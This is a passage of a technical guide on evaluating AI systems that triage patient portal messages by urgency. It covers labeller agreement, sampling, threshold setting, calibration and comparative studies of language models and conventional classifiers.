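They agree on 182 messages, or 91%. Most of that agreement is easy, because both nurses call about nine messages in ten non-urgent and would often agree even if they labelled at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Nurse A calls 11% of messages urgent and nurse B 10%, so by chance they would agree on 0.11 × 0.10 + 0.89 × 0.90 = 0.812 of them. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could be:

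(0.91 − 0.812) / (1 − 0.812) ≈ 0.52

This kappa is conventionally called "moderate" agreement, but with only 200 messages its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.31 to 0.73. *Agreement between physicians and non-physician clinicians in starting antiretroviral therapy* reports a similar gap between raw agreement and kappa. Nurses and physicians in Uganda agreed on the functional status of 82.7% of patients, but the kappa was only 0.40.

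Of the 30 messages that at least one nurse called urgent, both nurses called 12 urgent. This simpler figure is the most useful one for a safety committee. If nurse A's labels were the reference and nurse B were the sorter, nurse B would have a sensitivity of 55% (12 of 22). A sorter that scored 95% against nurse A's labels would have learned nurse A's habits, which may not be the same as recognising urgency.

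The same sorter can score differently depending on how disputed messages are counted. For example, two nurses might both mark 12 test messages as urgent and disagree on another 18. A sorter that flags all 12 agreed messages and 6 of the disputed ones has a sensitivity of 100% if a message counts as urgent only when both nurses marked it so, and 60% (18 of 30) if one nurse is enough.

Moura Junior and colleagues tested six language models on real patient messages, and the results depended on how urgency was decided. Five neurologists labelled 503 messages and agreed unanimously on 384. Five of the six models caught every message that all the neurologists called urgent, but there were only 13 of these, judging from the published percentages. When urgency was decided by majority vote, there were about 60 urgent messages. GPT-5's sensitivity was still 98% by that standard, but its specificity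 fell from 87% to 79%. The sensitivity of the weakest model, GPT-OSS 20B, fell from 69% to 57%. The unanimous standard excludes the 119 messages on which the neurologists disagreed, but a system in live use would have to sort those too.

The paper also reports a Fleiss' kappa, which can measure agreement among more than two labellers, of at least 0.80 in a practice round of 50 messages. Labellers disagreed on 119 of the 503 messages in the full set, so kappa there was probably no higher than about 0.6. A centre should therefore calculate agreement on the test set itself.

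Kappa also depends on how common urgent messages are. If the two nurses had agreed on 91 urgent and 91 non-urgent messages and still differed on 18, their raw agreement would again be 91%, but kappa would be 0.82. A supplier that reports kappa should therefore also report the four counts used to calculate it.

People disagree more when a scale has more levels, though much of the disagreement is minor. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), two clinicians rated the safety of emergency triage tools' advice from 1 to 6. They gave the same score 37.5% of the time and were within one point 87.5% of the time. A centre could expect a similar pattern, although the clinicians were judging tools rather than patients' messages. A one-point difference matters most where it crosses the line between urgent and not urgent, so the guide needs the most examples there.

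### Four sources of labels

The easiest label to obtain is the category the patient chose, but in Southern California those categories were right for only 44% of messages. *Low agreement among patients and clinicians about urgency and safety to wait* also found poor agreement about urgency in after-hours primary care. Patients' choices are a useful baseline for the sorter to beat, but they are too unreliable to serve as the reference labels.

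Labels can also come from what staff did at the time, which is already in the record. The order in which they opened messages is a poor guide to urgency, since most of the clinicians whom Apathy and colleagues interviewed did not rank messages. Their replies are more informative. For example, "Go to the emergency department" is strong evidence that the clinician considered the message urgent. But a nurse who telephoned may have left no written reply, a reply sent three days late may describe a problem that has already passed, and labels taken from past decisions copy any bias in them. Messages may also be hard to link to other records. In *Unseen Insights*, a study of messages to eye clinics, researchers could not link messages to appointments or charts, so they could not tell which ones had led to a same-day visit.

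Later events, such as an emergency visit within two days, are misleading labels in both directions, although they seem more objective. A nurse who reads about a spreading infection and arranges antibiotics that afternoon may prevent the visit, which makes an urgent message look non-urgent. If another patient asks about a bill and breaks her wrist the next day, her message looks urgent. Visits to other hospitals may not appear in the centre's records. Later events are better for finding messages that clinicians should review than for labelling them.

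The best labels for a test set come from clinicians reviewing the messages afresh, because they can apply the written definition to what was known when each message arrived. This is slow and the reviewers will disagree, but the cost is manageable. At the $50 an hour that the pairwise ranking team paid its clinicians, having two of them each read 2,000 messages at one minute per message would cost about $3,300.

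Some developers use a language model to label messages instead. A Johns Hopkins team used GPT-4 to label about 100,000 messages, then trained a smaller BERT model on those labels to separate administrative messages from clinical ones. This is a cheap way to get training data. But if the test labels also came from GPT-4, the score would only measure how well the smaller model imitates GPT-4, including GPT-4's mistakes.

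### Sampling when urgent messages are rare

A random sample represents the inbox accurately but contains few urgent messages. Moura Junior and colleagues sampled at random and planned for 3–5% of messages to be urgent, or about 15 in 500. They calculated that this gave only about a 45% chance of distinguishing a model with 95% sensitivity from one with 80%. They accepted this limitation because their neurologists had limited time.

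The alternative is an enriched sample, in which clinicians read a larger share of the messages likely to be urgent. One way to find these is to use the sorter's flags. The centre then has to weight the results to reflect the mix of messages in the real inbox. Suppose a sorter has processed 100,000 messages, and clinicians read 500 random flagged messages and 500 random unflagged ones.

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
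|---|---:|---:|
| Messages in the inbox | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| Messages clinicians read | 500 | 500 |
| Urgent messages they found | 150 | 5 |
| Inbox messages represented by each one read | 10 | 190 |
| Estimated urgent messages in the inbox | 1,500 | 950 |

Without weighting, the sorter seems to catch 150 of 155 urgent messages, or 97%. With weighting, it catches 1,500 of 2,450, or 61%, because each of the five missed messages counts as 190.

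They also make the estimate uncertain. Finding five in 500 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.3% to 2.3%, which puts sensitivity between roughly 40% and 83%. The centre would learn more by having clinicians read 900 unflagged messages and 100 flagged ones.

Keywords such as "chest pain" can also help to find urgent messages, but a test set made only of keyword matches leaves out harder cases. Every message, including those that match no keyword, needs a known, nonzero chance of being selected. Labellers should not know how a message was selected, because they are more likely to label a message urgent if they expect it to be.

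### Several topics, attachments and the chart

If a message covers several topics, its urgency label should follow the most urgent sentence, and labellers should record the topics separately. Topics may be harder to label than urgency. In the study by Moura Junior and colleagues, neurologists agreed unanimously on the urgency of 76.3% of messages but on the type of only 66.4%, even though there were just four types and one included messages with multiple topics.

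Labellers should see whatever the nurse would see, including attachments and the patient's chart, because the aim is to find out which patients need a call. "Is this normal?" can't be judged without the attached photograph of a surgical wound. "I have a temperature of 38.3" may be routine for most patients, but it can be an emergency for someone having chemotherapy. If the sorter reads only the text and overlooks the wound, that should count as a miss. It helps if labellers also record whether the text alone would have been enough, so that the centre can tell whether it needs a better model or has to give the model more information.

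A model given a patient's chart may not use it. The pairwise ranking team trained and tested models with and without patients' diagnoses, medications and demographic details. With this information, one model's accuracy rose from 70% to 73%, another's did not change, and two did slightly worse. The clinicians who labelled the same messages said they often used the chart as a tie-breaker between two similar cases.

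### PMR-Bench

PMR-Bench, the benchmark from *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, uses pairs of messages to compare urgency instead of labelling each message urgent or non-urgent. The team argues that clinics define "urgent" too differently for labels to transfer between them, and that comparing two messages is simpler than placing one on a scale. The benchmark has 1,569 messages and 2,503 test pairs from three sources.

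| Source | Messages | Test pairs | Basis for the correct answer | Best model's accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| Reddit's medical advice forum | 1,121 | 1,502 | Verified clinicians' replies | 88% |
| Portal of a US hospital | 388 | 566 | Clinicians' replies | 77% |
| Messages written by experts | 60 | 435 | Direct comparison by nurses and physicians | 73% |

For the first two sources, a language model read the clinician's reply and inferred the message's level on the six-level scale. The team then paired messages from different levels. A language model checked each pair twice, with different instructions, and the team kept the pair only if both checks confirmed which patient was more urgent.

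This method produces many labels with little effort, but the labels depend on how staff responded as well as on how urgent the message was. In the team's example, a reply of "I can see you tomorrow" puts a message at level 3, while offering an opening next week puts it at level 4. A message could therefore be labelled less urgent because the clinician's schedule was full. The checks also removed the unclear pairs, so sorting a real inbox is probably harder than the test.

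The best model on all three sources was MedGemma-27B, a medical language model from Google that the team had trained further. On the hospital messages, it got 72% of the hard pairs right (less than two urgency levels apart) and 92% of the easy pairs (at least four levels apart). Guessing would score 50%. There were only 51 easy pairs, so it got about four wrong, each time putting a patient who needed emergency or same-day care behind one who needed home treatment or nothing.

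Nobody knows how well clinicians would do on the same test. Two clinicians compared the same 20 pairs and agreed on 17, but with so few pairs, their true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 97%.

The team also had models sort whole inboxes of about 30 messages. A model's score rises when it puts urgent messages near the top and falls when it leaves them near the bottom. The best score on hospital messages, counting only the ten messages at each end, was 0.77. A clinic cannot convert this score into a number of missed emergencies. The inboxes were unusual, since 5 of the 31 hospital messages were at level 1.

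A ranking shows which messages are more urgent than others, but not whether the top one is urgent. If a clinic receives thirty refill requests, one of them will still rank first, and on a bad day the tenth message may also need a call within the hour. Without a cut-off, the centre can't calculate sensitivity or decide when to interrupt a nurse. Clinicians could choose a few reference messages that only just warrant a call, and the centre could include these in every ranking and flag everything above them. This would still require a definition of urgency and labelled messages.

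### Testing outside the live record

A centre can test a sorter on its own patients' messages before connecting it to the health record. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* (Gleason, 2026) describes a web interface at Johns Hopkins that runs inside the institution's firewall and cannot affect patient care. Staff load real messages and try different instructions for GPT-4.1, which labels each message as clinical or administrative and as urgent or routine, identifies whether the patient or a carer wrote it, and drafts a reply. They can view the results beside the original text or process a whole file at once. The team tried the interface on the 6,941 messages mentioned above, all medical advice requests from a group of older adults chosen for research on dementia.

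All four tasks together took about five seconds and cost at most 4.4 cents per message, or about $305 for the whole collection. The paper gives no accuracy results, because the team was testing whether the interface worked. Staff did find specific faults, such as the model labelling a message as written by a carer when the patient had only mentioned a spouse. They also asked for more information about each patient so they could judge the output.

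Software masks names, dates and other identifiers before a message goes to the model, which could affect test results. In a check of 110 items, the software missed 4 identifiers, so the team continued to treat every message as confidential. It also wrongly masked 17 items, sometimes including the names of medicines. If it masks "warfarin" in a message about a nosebleed, the model and the labeller both work from text that no longer shows that the patient takes a blood thinner. Labellers should use the original text if they have permission to read it.

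### Training on synthetic messages

Because urgent messages are rare and private, some developers have language models write examples. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) reports 13 case studies, including several sorters for patients' messages. One sorter reached 99.7% accuracy and caught every emergency, but GPT-4o had written both its training and test messages. In another study, GPT-4o-mini wrote messages from women recovering from caesarean sections and then scored 98% at classifying them.

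Such results show that a model can recover the intended label of a message that it or another model wrote. Real patients leave out the important symptom or mention it last. When the pairwise ranking team tried to generate portal messages, the language models could not match patients' tone and style, so experts wrote the messages by hand.

Only one of the 13 studies reports results on real patients' writing. In that study, two reviewers labelled 5,000 medication questions from an online forum as critical or general, and GPT-4.1 wrote extra critical questions for training. The extra questions raised GPT-4.1's macro-F1, a score that combines precision and sensitivity and gives both classes equal weight, from 0.78 to 0.85. This supports adding synthetic messages to training data when urgent examples are scarce. However, the questions came from a forum, not a patient portal, so a centre would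 still need to test the sorter on its own patients' messages.

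## Measuring accuracy and setting the threshold for urgency

Once clinicians have labelled the test messages, a centre can run the sorter on them and count the urgent messages it misses and the false alarms it raises. To set the threshold, the committee has to decide how many false alarms it will accept to avoid one miss.

### Why overall accuracy misleads

UCLA's sorter gives every primary care message a risk score and moves messages that score above 0.5 to the top of the staff queue. *Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support* reports that in a pilot on more than 15,000 messages, the sorter had a sensitivity of 75%, a specificity of 99%, a precision of 52% and an accuracy of 99%.

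These figures are enough to work out how rare urgent messages were. If *p* is the prevalence, the sorter correctly flags 0.75*p* of all messages and wrongly flags 0.01(1 − *p*). Precision is the first quantity divided by the sum of the two:

0.75*p* / (0.75*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*)) = 0.52

The solution is *p* ≈ 0.0142, or about 1.4%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true prevalence could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 1.6%. At 1.4%, 10,000 messages would divide up like this:

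| | Urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 107 | 99 | 206 |
| Unflagged | 35 | 9,759 | 9,794 |
| Total | 142 | 9,858 | 10,000 |

The sorter gets 9,866 messages right, an accuracy of 98.7%. Software that flagged nothing would get 9,858 right, or 98.6%. The difference is only eight messages because accuracy weighs every message equally, so the sorter's 99 false alarms cancel out nearly all of the 107 urgent messages it catches. Reading 99 routine messages early takes some of a nurse's time, but each of the 107 patients may have needed help that day.

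Precision is more informative, but it depends on how common urgent messages are. The UCLA team developed the sorter on 15,537 messages, of which 1,383 (8.9%) were high-risk according to a symptom checklist for triaging telephone calls. With the same sensitivity and specificity, precision on that mix would have been 88%. A supplier that tests its product on a set with an unusually high share of urgent messages can therefore report a higher precision than clinics will get in practice.

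Suppliers may also quote the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the sorter scores a randomly chosen urgent message higher than a randomly chosen non-urgent one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC is useful for comparing two sorters before anyone has set a threshold, but it does not show how many urgent messages either one would miss.

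For software that answers only yes or no, the AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Nguyen and colleagues report an AUROC of 91.05% for the Southern California cancer model, which is exactly the average of its sensitivity (97.62%) and specificity (84.48%). They therefore probably calculated the figure from yes-or-no labels, and it does not show how the model would perform at another threshold.

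### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

Suppose a flag means that a nurse reads the message promptly. Let *C* be the cost of a false alarm, in which she promptly reads a message that could have waited, and *M* the cost of a miss, in which an urgent message stays in the ordinary queue. If a message has probability *p* of being urgent, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*, and leaving it unflagged has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Flagging is the better choice when

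*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

which rearranges to

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *M*)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so nobody has to put a price on a missed stroke.

| How much worse a miss is than a false alarm | Flag when the probability of urgency exceeds |
|---:|---:|
| Equally bad | 50% |
| 10 times | 9.1% |
| 25 times | 3.8% |
| 50 times | 2.0% |
| 100 times | 1.0% |

The rule also shows how a given threshold weighs misses against false alarms. If UCLA's scores are true probabilities, a threshold of 0.5 is right only if a miss is no worse than a false alarm. The UCLA team wrote that aiming for sensitivity seemed appropriate given the consequences of missed messages, so it did consider a miss worse. Developers often use 0.5 because it is the default, and a committee should ask whether anyone chose it deliberately.

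Committee members may agree on the ratio more easily if someone asks them how many routine messages a nurse should read promptly to find one more urgent message. A member who answers 50 has chosen a threshold of about 2%. The answer should depend on the definition of urgent. Missing a message that needs emergency care is much worse than missing one that needs a visit tomorrow, so a centre that flags both may want a separate score and threshold for each.

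The table shows the effect of the choice on a hypothetical sorter whose scores are accurate probabilities. The sorter has processed 10,000 messages, 142 of them urgent. The last two columns give each false alarm a weight of 1.

| Threshold | Urgent messages caught | False alarms | Total cost if a miss counts as 10 | Total cost if a miss counts as 50 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 78 | 42 | 682 | 3,242 |
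| 10% | 114 | 206 | 486 | 1,606 |
| 2% | 134 | 686 | 766 | 1,086 |
| 0% (flag everything) | 142 | 9,858 | 9,858 | 9,858 |

If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the 10% threshold does the least harm overall. If a miss is 50 times as bad, the 2% threshold does the least harm. The same software has a sensitivity of 80% at the 10% threshold and 94% at the 2% threshold, so comparing two products by sensitivity alone is fair only if they raise a similar number of false alarms.

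The rule treats all false alarms as equally harmful, which is only roughly true. The hundredth false alarm of a morning does more harm than the first, because by then it delays urgent messages further down the queue. If the sorter only reorders messages, flagging all of them puts the nurse back to reading in order of arrival. Before adopting a threshold, a centre should work out how many flags a day it would produce and whether staff can review that many.

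### Why the scores must be calibrated

The rule requires a probability, and a sorter's score may not be one. Scores are calibrated if about 2% of the messages that score 0.02 are urgent, about 10% of those that score 0.10, and so on. A formula such as softmax always produces numbers between 0 and 1, but they may not be calibrated, even if they rank the messages well. For example, halving a set of calibrated scores would keep the messages in the same order, but a 2% threshold would then leave out messages with an almost 4% probability of being urgent.

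To check calibration, the centre groups test messages by score and compares each group's average score with the share that clinicians labelled urgent. This takes many labelled messages when the threshold is low. If 500 messages have an average score of 2%, about 10 should be urgent. But even if clinicians find exactly 10, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 3.7%. A threshold of 1% is appropriate if a miss is about 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and a threshold of 3.7% if it is about 26 times as bad. Labelling extra messages with scores close to the threshold is the most efficient way to narrow this range.

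Developers can correct poorly calibrated scores. One common method, Platt calibration, converts a raw score *s* into 1 / (1 + e^(−(*as* + *b*))). Developers choose *a* and *b* so that the results match clinicians' labels on a validation set, which contains messages used for neither training nor testing. The correction works only while new messages resemble those in the validation set.

A change in prevalence is enough to break it. Suppose a model's scores are calibrated for UCLA's development set, where 8.9% of messages were high-risk, and a clinic uses them where only 1.42% are. If urgent messages read the same in both places, the odds of urgency (*p* divided by 1 − *p*) have to be multiplied by

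(0.0142 / 0.9858) / (0.089 / 0.911) ≈ 0.147

In this example, an uncorrected score of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of 13%. To flag messages with a true probability of 2% or more, the clinic would need to set the threshold at 0.12. If it set the threshold at 0.02 without correcting the scores, it would flag messages with a true probability as low as 0.3%. The same problem arises whenever developers train on a sample with extra urgent messages and do not adjust the scores afterwards.

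A centre that cannot get calibrated scores can still set a threshold by counting misses and false alarms on labelled messages, weighted to match the real inbox. For each candidate threshold, it calculates *M* times the misses plus *C* times the false alarms, then chooses the threshold with the lowest total. It then needs to check that threshold on messages it did not use to choose it, because the choice partly reflects the quirks of the original set.

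None of this works for a large language model that returns only a label. Staff can only reword the instructions, for example by telling the model to flag a message if in doubt, and measure the effect.

### Thirteen tools on Medicaid patients' messages

Language models told to err on the side of caution do not always do so. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (August 2026), Basu, Patel and colleagues tested three leading language models with such instructions, along with several conventional tools. They used 2,000 text messages that 1,679 patients in Virginia, Washington and Ohio sent between January 2023 and November 2025. All the patients had Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes.

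Three physicians labelled every message without seeing the tools' output or, at first, one another's labels. They settled disagreements by majority vote, and a senior physician decided the remaining cases. They found hazards in 165 messages (8.2%), including psychiatric symptoms, worsening drug use, problems in pregnancy and metabolic emergencies.

The researchers compared 13 configurations. Seven were conventional tools, for which they used another 1,280 labelled messages, 570 to fit the models and 710 to set thresholds and calibrate scores. The language models received a "safety prompt" telling them to put patient safety first and to escalate when in doubt. Three further configurations also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software added eight labelled examples to each prompt, chosen for their similarity to the new message.

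| Configuration | Hazards caught, of 165 | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags per 1,000 messages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 30% | 87% | 143 |
| GPT-5.5 | 53 | 32% | 86% | 153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 2% | 99% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with examples | 36 | 22% | 92% | 94 |
| GPT-5.5 with examples | 43 | 26% | 89% | 124 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with examples | 4 | 2% | 98% | 21 |
| Keyword and pattern rules | 10 | 6% | 98% | 21 |
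| Logistic regression on word frequencies | 160 | 97% | 9% | 913 |
| Decision trees on sentence meanings | 70 | 42% | 72% | 289 |
| Classifier with separate hazard categories | 11 | 7% | 97% | 31 |
| Action recommender | 70 | 42% | 80% | 217 |
| Controller, set to maximise its reward | 154 | 93% | 9% | 914 |
| Controller, threshold tuned for sensitivity | 4 | 2% | 99.7% | 5 |

The researchers had decided in advance that a tool would need at least 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity to be used without a physician. None of the 13 tools met this standard, nor did any of 217 combinations in which the tools voted or any of 156 in which two tools both had to flag a message. The best balanced combination had a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 58%.

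The language models did better than chance, but not by much. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 14% of the messages and caught 30% of the hazards, while flagging 14% at random would have caught about 14%. Changing the threshold would not have made the conventional tools accurate, because even the best of them, with an AUROC of 0.61, often scored a harmless message above a dangerous one.

The benchmark is arguably too low for sorting messages. Basu and colleagues modelled it on the trial of a device that the FDA has authorised to diagnose diabetic eye disease from photographs without a clinician. A sorter that just passed would still miss one hazard in five. At UCLA's prevalence of about 1.4%, roughly one in 19 of its flags would be correct. Meeting the benchmark would therefore not have made any of these tools safe to use alone, and they all fell far short of it.

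#### One controller, two thresholds

The controller in the last two rows was part of a system already in use. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts software to maximise a reward, and set the penalty for a missed hazard at 25 times that for a false alarm. By the threshold rule, the controller should flag any message with a probability of a hazard above 1 in 26, or 3.8%. The average probability in the test was 8.2%. A tool that can barely distinguish messages gives nearly all of them a probability close to the average, so it should flag nearly all of them, and the controller flagged 91%.

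At the other setting, with a threshold meant to produce high sensitivity, the same controller flagged 10 of 2,000 messages and caught four hazards. Both versions rank the messages equally well, with an AUROC of 0.56, and Basu and colleagues attribute the difference in results to where the thresholds fell. They had set every threshold on validation messages before the test, and the calibrated scores were a visibly poor fit for the test messages. A centre that takes its threshold from a supplier's data runs the same risk, and a lack of false alarms would not alert it to the problem.

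#### The two screens that passed

The researchers set a second target, a sensitivity of at least 80% with a clinician reviewing every flagged message. Two arrangements met it.

| Per 1,000 messages | Logistic regression at an adjusted threshold | Any message that at least two of the 13 tools flag |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sensitivity | 85.5% | 93.9% |
| Messages for clinicians to review | 729 | 878 |
| Hazards caught | 70.5 | 77.5 |
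| Hazards missed | 12 | 5 |

These results look better than they are. The logistic regression lets clinicians skip 27% of the messages, but those contain 14.5% of the hazards. Skipping 27% at random would miss about 27% of the hazards, so the tool roughly halves the number missed. In the second arrangement, about one in 24 (4.1%) of the messages that clinicians would not review contained a hazard. The researchers also chose the logistic regression's threshold by comparing results on the test messages, so the model would probably do somewhat worse on new messages.

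Whether such a screen is worth using depends on the ratio *M*/*C*. The screen is better than giving no messages priority if *M*/*C* is greater than the number of false alarms divided by the number of urgent messages it catches. It is better than having clinicians read every message promptly if *M*/*C* is less than the number of non-urgent messages it leaves unflagged divided by the number of urgent messages it misses.

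For the logistic regression, these limits are about 9 and 22. A committee that thinks a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm should therefore prefer to have clinicians read everything promptly. The limits for the second arrangement are about 10 and 23, before counting the expense of running 13 tools. UCLA's sorter had 107 catches, 35 misses, 99 false alarms and 9,759 correctly unflagged messages, so it is worth using if a miss is considered anywhere from about 1 to 280 times as bad as a false alarm. Its sensitivity is lower than either screen's, but it is much more useful on its own clinic's messages.

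#### Scripted and real messages

The same language models did far better on 41 messages that physicians had written for testing, 27 of which described hazards.

| Sensitivity | Scripted messages | Real messages | Scripted, with examples | Real, with examples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 30% | 100% | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85% | 32% | 100% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 2% | 74% | 2% |

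Claude caught 81% of the scripted hazards. Because there were only 27, its true sensitivity on such messages could be anywhere from 63% to 92%, but even 63% is twice its result on real messages. Adding labelled examples to the prompt improved all three models on the scripted messages but made two of them worse on the real ones. A centre that had tested only on scripted messages would have bought the version with examples and expected it to catch every hazard.

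Basu and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to how patients write. The real messages were written at a fourth- to fifth-grade level, compared with nearly sixth-grade for the scripted ones, and 59% contained colloquial expressions, compared with 20% of the scripted ones. This may explain part of the gap, but the real messages also had fewer abbreviations and fewer references that depend on unstated context, which should have made them easier. They were also shorter, averaging 28 words against 39. Patients may leave out the symptom that makes a situation hazardous, which physicians tend to include when they write test messages.

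#### How far the results apply

The researchers removed purely administrative messages, such as refill requests and billing questions, before the test. The tools' measured specificity would probably be higher on a full inbox, because a request for an invoice is easy to leave unflagged. If half of an inbox were administrative and the logistic regression flagged none of it, clinicians would review about 365 of every 1,000 messages instead of 729. Sensitivity, where the language models failed, would not change.

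The patients came from a care management programme and used emergency departments heavily, so other Medicaid patients may write about different problems. Each tool also processed one message at a time, without the earlier conversation or the chart. A nurse who can read the earlier messages might recognise "It's happening again" as a hazard, but that message alone may not give a tool enough information to do so. If the physicians had more information about a patient than the tools had, no tool could have found some of the hazards they labelled.

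The language models were not trained on this task, and suppliers can reasonably argue that training would help. But the conventional tools were trained on messages from the same programme and also did badly, perhaps because 570 messages contain so few hazards. Gemini flagged just 13 of 2,000 messages, although it was told to escalate when in doubt. A capable model would not be expected to flag so few, so a centre that wanted to use it should first rule out a fault in the prompt or in how the software read the model's answers.

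Several of the researchers work for Waymark, the company behind the deployed system, but the results are not flattering to its product. Although the paper recommends Waymark's controller as a first-stage screen, logistic regression, a far simpler method, caught six more hazards with nine fewer false alarms.

### Better results elsewhere

#### Messages to an epilepsy clinic

Moura Junior and colleagues, whose labelling the previous section described, also tested language models on real messages without training them, and got much better results. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages and cover the 60 messages that most of the five neurologists called urgent.

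| Model | Where it ran | Urgent messages caught, of 60 | Specificity | Flags per 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | Cloud | 59 | 79% | 306 |
| GPT-4o | Cloud | 53 | 87% | 223 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Hospital's own computers | 49 | 88% | 203 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Cloud | 47 | 89% | 193 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Hospital's own computers | 45 | 81% | 252 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Hospital's own computers | 34 | 95% | 113 |

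GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout passed the benchmark that all 13 configurations had failed on the Medicaid messages, but this test had only 60 urgent messages, too few to rule out a true sensitivity below 80%. GPT-5 missed one urgent message but flagged nearly a third of the inbox. On these messages, GPT-5 would be worth using if a miss were about 2 to 350 times as bad as a false alarm. For GPT-4o the range is about 1 to 55, so GPT-5 would be the better choice for a committee that considers a miss 100 times as bad, despite its extra false alarms.

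Moura Junior and colleagues conclude that such systems can rule out urgent messages without missing one. That claim rests on the 13 messages unanimously rated urgent, and a model that catches all 13 could still have a true sensitivity of 75%. Their main measure of safety is negative predictive value, the share of unflagged messages that are not urgent. Like accuracy, it can be high because most messages are not urgent. GPT-OSS 20B missed 26 of the 60 urgent messages and still scored 94%, while flagging nothing would have scored 88%.

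Yesil (2026) reports in *LLMs Triage Urgent Patient Portal Messages Match Cloud Performance* that the journal *npj Digital Medicine* has since published the study. The figures above come from the earlier preprint. Yesil, a physician, sees the locally run models, given their performance, as a way for hospitals to screen messages without sending them to outside servers, but warns that accurate labels do not by themselves improve patients' health.

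#### Outpatient messages in central Illinois

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Automating Outpatients’ Message Classifications* (Shifa, Ali and Foulger, 2025) reports even higher figures from a health system in Illinois. GPT-4o classified urgency correctly in 90% of messages with instructions alone, and in 97.5% after further training on the health system's own messages. The researchers divided 280 labelled messages into ten parts, trained the model on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test.

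An accuracy of 97.5% means about seven errors in 280 messages. Shifa and colleagues explain why accuracy can mislead and why sensitivity matters most for urgent messages, but they publish only accuracy for urgency. If 28 of the messages were urgent, the sensitivity could range from 75%, if all seven errors were missed urgent messages, to 100%, if all seven were false alarms.

Urgent messages were probably much more common in this set than in an ordinary inbox. A simple logistic regression got 76% of the messages right, but if only 3% had been urgent, it could have scored about 97% by flagging nothing. The small number of messages is another reason for caution. The trained model scored 97.8% when it labelled urgency, the number of topics and the topics themselves, but 96.0% when it labelled only the number of topics. This is possible because the researchers ran separate experiments, but a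 harder task would normally produce a lower score.

#### Simulated messages to kidney specialists

*Large language model triaging of simulated nephrology patient inbox messages* (Pham, Thongprayoon and colleagues, 2024) reported one of the first encouraging results. Two kidney specialists wrote 150 messages for the study: 50 emergencies, 50 that needed attention within two or three days, and 50 that could wait. GPT-4, then the latest model behind ChatGPT, put 93% in the right group and never mistook an emergency for a message that could wait.

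Pham and colleagues warned that real messages are often more ambiguous than the clear clinical scenarios in their study, and the Medicaid results support this. They also retested GPT-4 two weeks after the first test, using the same messages in a different order. It again got 140 of 150 right, but not the same 140, and it recognised 49 of the 50 emergencies, up from 46. A centre that runs a test only once could therefore report a sensitivity of either 92% or 98% for the same model and messages. Fixing the model's settings, as Moura Junior and colleagues did for five of their six models, reduces this variation.

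### What could explain the gap

The kidney study's use of simulated messages explains its results, and the Illinois study is hard to compare with the others because it reports no sensitivity figures. The contrast between the epilepsy and Medicaid studies is harder to explain. Both used real messages, labels from several physicians and models released around the same time, and both gave the models a single message without the patient's chart.

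Neither study trained its language models on the task, so training cannot be the reason. Training did help in *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, where it raised two small models' scores for sorting an inbox by 15 and 16 points over untrained models of the same size. A trained model might therefore do better on the Medicaid messages than these three did, but that would not explain the epilepsy results.

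The instructions are a more likely cause. The neurologists' guide defined a message as urgent if it needed immediate clinical attention, and gave "I'm out of medication", "I have a bad rash" and "Abnormal lab result" as examples. According to their supplementary material, Moura Junior and colleagues put the same three examples into the models' prompt, so the models and the neurologists were working from nearly the same definition. Running out of seizure tablets is also easy to recognise in writing. All the neurologists agreed on both the urgency and the type of ten urgent messages, seven of which were prescription questions. A general instruction to put safety first gives a model much less guidance, particularly when hazards range from an overdose to a mother's low mood.

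How the researchers selected messages may matter as much. Moura Junior and colleagues used only the first message in each conversation, which usually explains what the patient wants, whereas the Medicaid set could include replies sent partway through an exchange. The single-disease clinic also handled a narrower range of problems than a general service does, and its inbox included requests for forms and records, which are easy to leave unflagged.

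A centre can find out at little cost which of these matters for its own patients by running one model on the same few thousand labelled messages three times, first with a general safety instruction, then with the centre's full labelling guide as the prompt, and then with the guide and the earlier messages in each conversation. If sensitivity rises sharply on the second run, the problem was the definition of urgency. If it rises on the third, the sorter needs access to the whole conversation. If it stays near 30% throughout, rewording the prompt is unlikely to help, and the centre should keep having staff read every message promptly while it collects enough labelled messages to train its own model.

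## Testing whether some patients' messages are sorted worse

A sorter can have high overall sensitivity and still do poorly for a small group. If it catches 87% of urgent messages from most patients but only 50% from the 3% who write in Spanish, its overall sensitivity is still about 86%. A centre has to test for such gaps separately. It should also find out how evenly its staff sort messages from different groups now, because the sorter has to do better than they do.

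### How evenly staff sort messages

The largest study of staff triage comes from Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system where nurses and medical assistants screen most messages to primary care. Mitchell Tang of Columbia University and others published it in *JAMA Network Open* in August 2026. They analysed 3,619,390 messages that 511,020 adults sent between 2021 and 2023. According to Medical Economics' *How patients write portal messages may decide whether their physician ever sees* (2026), someone on the care team replied to 77.5% of messages, and the clinician the patient had written to replied to 32.0%.

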